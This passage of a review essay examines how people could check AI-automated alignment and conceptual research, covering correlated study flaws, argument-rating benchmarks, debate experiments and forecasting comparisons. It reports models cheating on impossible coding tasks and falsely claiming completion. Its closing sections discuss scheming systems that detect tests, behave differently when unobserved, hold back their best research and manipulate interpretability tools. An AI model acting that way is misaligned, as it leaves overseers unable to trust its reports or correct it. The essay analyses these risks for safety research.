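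4. Developers train agents on human approval, which removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.
5. The assessment combines many results whose errors may be related. Anyone who treats the results as independent will be overconfident, even if each study describes its own uncertainty correctly.
6. In most fields, later work would expose the mistake. Here, developers may release a dangerous system first.

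An invented example shows how training on approval can mislead reviewers. Suppose a set of AI-written reports contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They find 91 of the 110 errors, a recall of 83%. Training then removes 90 of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, and the reviewers find 10 of the remaining 20. The reports have improved, since reviewers now miss 10 errors instead of 19. But reviewers who still believe their recall is 83% will think they have missed only about two.

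AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can see that it is being tested. Later systems might rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

It is unclear how often reviewers would miss such errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of attempts. This is good evidence that agents misreport their work when they cannot succeed, but the evaluators could detect it because they knew the tasks were impossible. Huang and colleagues' study of deep research reports is more relevant to what reviewers miss. PhD students in that study overlooked at least 28% of the errors planted in reports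 about their own fields, although they could look up the answers. Reviewers may well do worse on questions whose answers they cannot look up.

### Five studies with the same flaw

Agreement among several studies is weaker evidence of safety if the studies could share a flaw. Suppose an AI system is dangerous and each of five studies has a 20% chance of missing the danger. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If there is also a 10% chance that a shared flaw makes all five miss it, the total rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2⁵, or about 10%.

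| Number of studies | Chance that all miss the danger if errors are independent | Chance that all miss it with a 10% risk of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 10% |

Adding more studies with the same flaw cannot bring the figure below about 10%. Going from five studies to ten makes almost no difference, but adding one study that avoids the flaw would halve the figure to 5%, even if that study misses the danger half the time. Developers with money for one more study should therefore usually choose a different method over a better version of the same one.

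The risk of a shared flaw can greatly change the final assessment. Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, and suppose a safe system would always pass all five studies. Five passes would reduce the chance of danger to about 1 in 12,500 if the studies' errors were independent, but only to about 1 in 41 with the risk of a shared flaw.

Bowkis and colleagues give an example in which ten papers all conclude that a new system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Papers can also share an error because the same AI model wrote them, the same kind of people reviewed them, or they use the same methods. Shared errors may be a bigger problem in AI research than in human research, since many agents are copies of one model, and they can produce far more papers for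 someone to combine.

Comparing studies in pairs would not always reveal that their failures are related. Three studies could each miss a danger half the time, and any two of them could both miss it a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. Yet all three could also miss it together a quarter of the time, twice the one-eighth rate for independent studies.

Safety engineers use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to map which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. These diagrams can include only assumptions that someone has noticed, and the 10% in the example is itself a judgement. Bowkis and colleagues also consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, which would simplify the dependencies but require developers to trust the agent's choice. They suggest testing how well agents forecast groups of related events, since the outcomes would show whether the agents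 had understood how the events depend on one another.

### The case for optimism

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely, partly because AI systems would at first only need to do research as well as the best human experts, whom they could then help with harder problems. People who think human researchers could solve the alignment problem by themselves must already believe that researchers can recognise good work. This is a fair point, although researchers may have less reason to trust an AI system's intentions than a colleague's.

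The more important argument is that empirical research can help people check conceptual research better. People may not be able to test an argument about future AI systems, but they can test a method for judging arguments by trying it on questions with known answers. These experiments are much easier to evaluate than philosophy. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to run very many experiments on how to check other kinds of research.

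Experts can also often agree on how good an argument is without agreeing on the answer. Two philosophers who disagree about free will may give a student's essay on the subject the same mark and consider the same objection its most serious problem. According to Carlsmith, analytic philosophers agree reasonably well about which arguments are new and which objections are strong. Developers can use such agreement to train and test AI systems.

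A whole field can admire a careful argument for a false conclusion, so agreement about an argument's quality is only limited evidence that its conclusion is true. A method that works on questions with known answers may also fail on harder questions whose answers are unknown. Bowkis and colleagues emphasise that nobody can directly confirm that it works on the harder questions without already being able to judge them.

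The two accounts overlap. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly a conceptual project, since someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. Bowkis and colleagues recommend many of the same experiments. The accounts differ mainly on how far the results of those experiments will carry over, which researchers can partly find out.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) measures how well experts agree about the quality of arguments. The first version of the collection contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for qualities including how central the point it attacked was, how much it weakened that point and whether its claims were correct.

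One of the texts presents an argument from two facts to a moral conclusion: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This sounds plausible but is wrong, because the premise only describes what she believes. Another critique is that anyone who accepts the second premise must also accept her moral views.

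Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, and the correct one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the mistaken critique 0.9. Readers can see that the experts were right without knowing whether facts can ever imply moral conclusions.

To test agreement more thoroughly, four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to within 0.3, and only three large ones remained. The raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views about its conclusion. Large disagreements most often arose because people had interpreted a text differently, which suggests that clearer writing would make arguments easier to evaluate.

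These results support Carlsmith's claim about agreement, but the raters were a small group who had worked on the same project. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have disagreed more. Discussion can also lead people to agree on a mistake, although these raters were told to change a score only when they heard a good reason.

The team used a larger version of the collection for a test of AI systems in August 2026. As Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, explain, the index combines three measures:

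| Measure | What the AI system does | Weight | Estimated highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated arguments | Judges 1,461 arguments against 560 texts | 60% | 85 |
| Consistency | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 20% | 100 |
| Decision theory | Answers 407 multiple-choice questions | 20% | 100 |

Epoch AI scores the rated arguments by correlating the system's overall ratings with the experts' average and multiplying by 100. The highest possible score is about 85 because the experts' own ratings vary, and weighting makes the ceiling for the whole index 91. Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6, and scores had risen steadily since late 2024. The researchers loosely estimated that systems would approach the limit on rated arguments in about a year.

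A system that scores 85 agrees with these experts about as closely as the measure allows, but its judgement may still be wrong. One expert rated nearly all the arguments, so if that expert tends to overlook a certain kind of mistake, a system that notices it will lose marks. The test therefore becomes less useful as AI systems approach the experts' level, which is when evaluators most need to know which of them to believe.

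The consistency measure needs no expert ratings. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2035, and a 40% chance that this will happen and governments will respond with a basic income. These estimates can't both be right, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Such inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a system's reasoning on a subject, but consistency is much weaker evidence in its favour, since false answers can also be consistent with each other.

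An experiment on moral arguments illustrates the difference between consistent and valid judgments. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers had a small language model write eight answers to each question, compare every pair and learn from its own preferences. The model saw each pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. This removed one kind of inconsistency from the training signal, but the signal still contained no outside information about which arguments were good. The paper's subtitle says the training made the model "decisive but pliable".

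A score can also reflect something other than reasoning. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary test of AI systems, varied the output format, the wording of the question and whether the system saw the original text. If changing the format changes the score as much as changing the system does, the test is weak evidence of which system reasons better.

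These tests mostly use short passages, and judging a long, original piece of philosophy is harder. The *AI philosophy competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, is judged by philosophers. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the results are due at the end of January. The judges' comments may be more informative than their ranking, because the comments could show whether the weak entries contain mistakes or are merely unoriginal.

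### Planted flaws and held-out findings

Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and seeing whether AI help lets people find more of them. The test has to include sound arguments as well, because AI help might make people more suspicious without making them better judges. Suppose that people working alone reject 40% of flawed arguments and 20% of sound ones, and that with an AI assistant they reject 70% of flawed arguments and 50% of sound ones. They find many more flaws with the assistant, but if half the arguments are flawed, they are right 60% of the time with or without it.

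Held-out findings are another source of known answers. Researchers take a result that an AI system has not seen, perhaps because it came after the system's training ended, and ask non-specialists to reach it with the system's help. Carlsmith gives the example of physicists who know little string theory and use AI to reproduce recent results in it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a completed project and comparing the agent's next steps with those of the human researchers.

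Both tests are proposals, and neither work reports results. The closest published experiment is probably the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, but its two projects are too few to measure how much a particular checking method helps. Completed projects may also be easier than open ones, because people tend to finish and write up projects that produced a clear answer.

Carlsmith suggests creating known answers for subjects that have none. Researchers could build a simulated civilisation, ask AI systems to predict what will happen in it, and then run the simulation. This would test whether a checking method helps people recognise good predictions about a complicated society, but it would not show that the simulated society resembles the real one.

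### Debate and decomposition

Scalable oversight is an attempt to develop fixed procedures in which AI helps people judge work that they could not judge unaided. In one such procedure, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Proponents hope that a false answer will have a weakness that the opponent can point out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which human judges answered questions about little-known facts in science and technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates. When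 a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

Debate therefore seems to help people correct false beliefs, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. If about 92 people judged these debates, which would fit the percentages, a group that guessed would do at least as well about 9% of the time. Judges who answered a related question after the debate improved from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. A weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

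AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. No method of combining AI judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges. In groups that lacked diversity, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, while the opposite happened in diverse groups. We would expect this if similar AI judges tend to share mistakes, and it is another reason to add a different kind of reviewer rather than another copy.

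*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports another experiment on criticism. One AI system proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker system judged the solution. The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

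In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge checks the criticism. This is still a hypothesis, because it is based on only five pairings.

If that is right, debate may help less with conceptual research. A critic of a program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can check this by working through what the program does with that input. A critic of a safety assessment might say that an experiment on a small model provides no evidence about a large one. The judge can check whether the assessment relies on that experiment, but has no similar way to check whether the objection is correct.

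Decomposition means breaking a difficult judgement into smaller ones. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained people could evaluate new research in string theory this way, however small the pieces. But specialists checking work slightly above their own level are in a much better position. Dividing a problem can also help even if some parts remain matters of judgement.

Combining judgements about the parts of an argument can be harder than judging each part. In mathematics, a proof is valid if every step is valid. But suppose that a safety assessment depends on ten claims all being true, and reviewers correctly give each a 95% chance. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, but it could be anywhere from 50% to 95% depending on how they are related. Developers therefore can't work out how safe the system is from these ten judgements alone, and Bowkis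 and colleagues find that existing methods of scalable oversight do not deal with this problem satisfactorily.

### Forecasts scored once events occur

Forecasts are the easiest kind of conceptual research to check, if people can wait for the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

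Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. A referee who rewards confident writing does not create the same incentive for honesty.

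Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters. In the summer 2026 round, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The table gives the bots' score against the professionals in each round, where 0 would be a tie:

| Round | Bots' score per question |
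|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.935), but the two teams may still differ in skill. The p-value implies a standard error of about three points, so either team could plausibly be ahead by as much as six. Even a six-point gap would be much smaller than the 20-point gap in mid-2025, so the bots have clearly improved.

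Four of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot. Combining more bots made the forecasts worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. This is further evidence that the quality of opinions matters more than their number.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the best systems had probably caught up. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that a sports or climate database can settle some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, because its clients want forecasts about new risks and unfamiliar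 political situations, but its objection is reasonable.

Forecasters on ForecastBench see a market price for some questions, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that, after correcting for the number of forecasters, none did better. A system could therefore do well by copying the price. To measure what a system adds, evaluators should compare its forecasts with the price or withhold the price.

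Short-range accuracy may not carry over to long-range claims for several reasons. Someone who forecasts how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter can look at many earlier quarters and follow the news until the question closes, but there are no earlier cases of an AI system that can outthink its developers. Someone forecasting next quarter can also assume that most things will stay the same, while the state of the world in 2040 depends on a long series of events, each of which can change what happens next. Forecasters who are scored every few weeks can correct their methods, but someone who forecasts 2040 will have to wait more than a decade to find out whether they were right.

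Forecasts of rare events are hard to check even when the results arrive quickly. Suppose an assessor gives each new AI system a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the true figure is 10%. There is still a 35% chance that ten releases in a row will cause no disaster. Ten safe releases would make the assessor look accurate, although the estimate was ten times too low.

Evaluators can get some information sooner by asking what a long-range argument implies about the next year or two. For example, the argument that AI systems will become harder to control as they improve implies that developers should see signs of this in successive models. If a short-range prediction fails, evaluators have good reason to doubt the argument, but a correct prediction supports it only if people who reject the argument expected something else.

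### Evidence about the system that did the work

Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) defends judging philosophical writing partly by who wrote it. It accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but argues that readers have better reason to take a difficult passage seriously when a respected colleague has chosen each word with care and expertise than when the colleague has merely approved text from a language model.

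An AI system's equivalent of a reputation is its record on similar tasks with known answers. If a system makes no serious errors on 100 representative test tasks, its rate of serious errors on such tasks is probably below 3%, because a system with a 3% rate would pass all 100 only about 5% of the time. This calculation is valid only for tasks like those in the test, so evaluators who want to use the record as evidence about harder questions have to argue that the system will behave the same way on them.

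Carlsmith's physics example tests generalisation from one level of difficulty to the next, but a series of such tests is better than one. If accuracy falls from 95% to 93% and then 91% as the problems become harder, evaluators can make a cautious guess about the next level, but if it falls from 95% to 70%, they should not trust the system on harder problems. Even a smooth trend could break once people can no longer mark the answers, because training can then only reward what looks right.

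Developers have trained some models to reason at length before answering, which has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without this ability and found that the ability made little difference to how well they judged arguments. The error measure fell slightly for Claude Opus 4.1, from 0.090 to 0.086, and rose for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers' best guess was that training on easily checked subjects had not carried over to conceptual ones.

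These models are now old, and scores on the later index have kept rising. General improvements in AI have therefore improved conceptual judgement too, though training on mathematics and code may not be the cause. The 2025 result is still a good reason to test conceptual judgement directly instead of inferring it from how well a system proves theorems.

A training task can also resemble the real one without teaching the right skill. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can check its predictions. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict a misleading score.

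Tools that read a system's internal activity can provide evidence that its behaviour does not. Carlsmith imagines a tool good enough to show what a system is trying to do. People who could not follow the system's research could then at least tell whether it was doing its best. A much weaker tool could still be useful if it ruled out certain kinds of deception. For example, if a system writes that an argument has no serious objections but its internal activity indicates that it has thought of one, reviewers would know to keep looking.

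Researchers have to test these tools too, usually on models they have deliberately trained to lie or misbehave. A tool that works on those models may miss deception that arose in another way, so its readings are one more proxy. An honest system can also believe a bad argument, and a tool that correctly finds no deception won't reveal the mistake.

Process-focused evidence is least reliable when a system is scheming. Such a system may recognise a test and work carefully in it, then behave differently when it thinks nobody can check. Even many good results would then show only how it behaves when it expects to be checked. It might also hold back its best research, and reviewers who see only the work it submits could not tell. Carlsmith warns that a sufficiently capable system might manipulate the internal activity that interpretability tools measure.

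Developers therefore need evidence against scheming before they can rely on a good record, and some of that evidence must come from elsewhere. They can create situations in which a scheming system would have something to gain and no apparent reason to suspect a test. They can also study whether the system has the abilities that scheming requires, such as recognising when it is in training. If they cannot rule out scheming, Carlsmith thinks they will need strong ways of judging the research itself, which are hardest to find for conceptual work.
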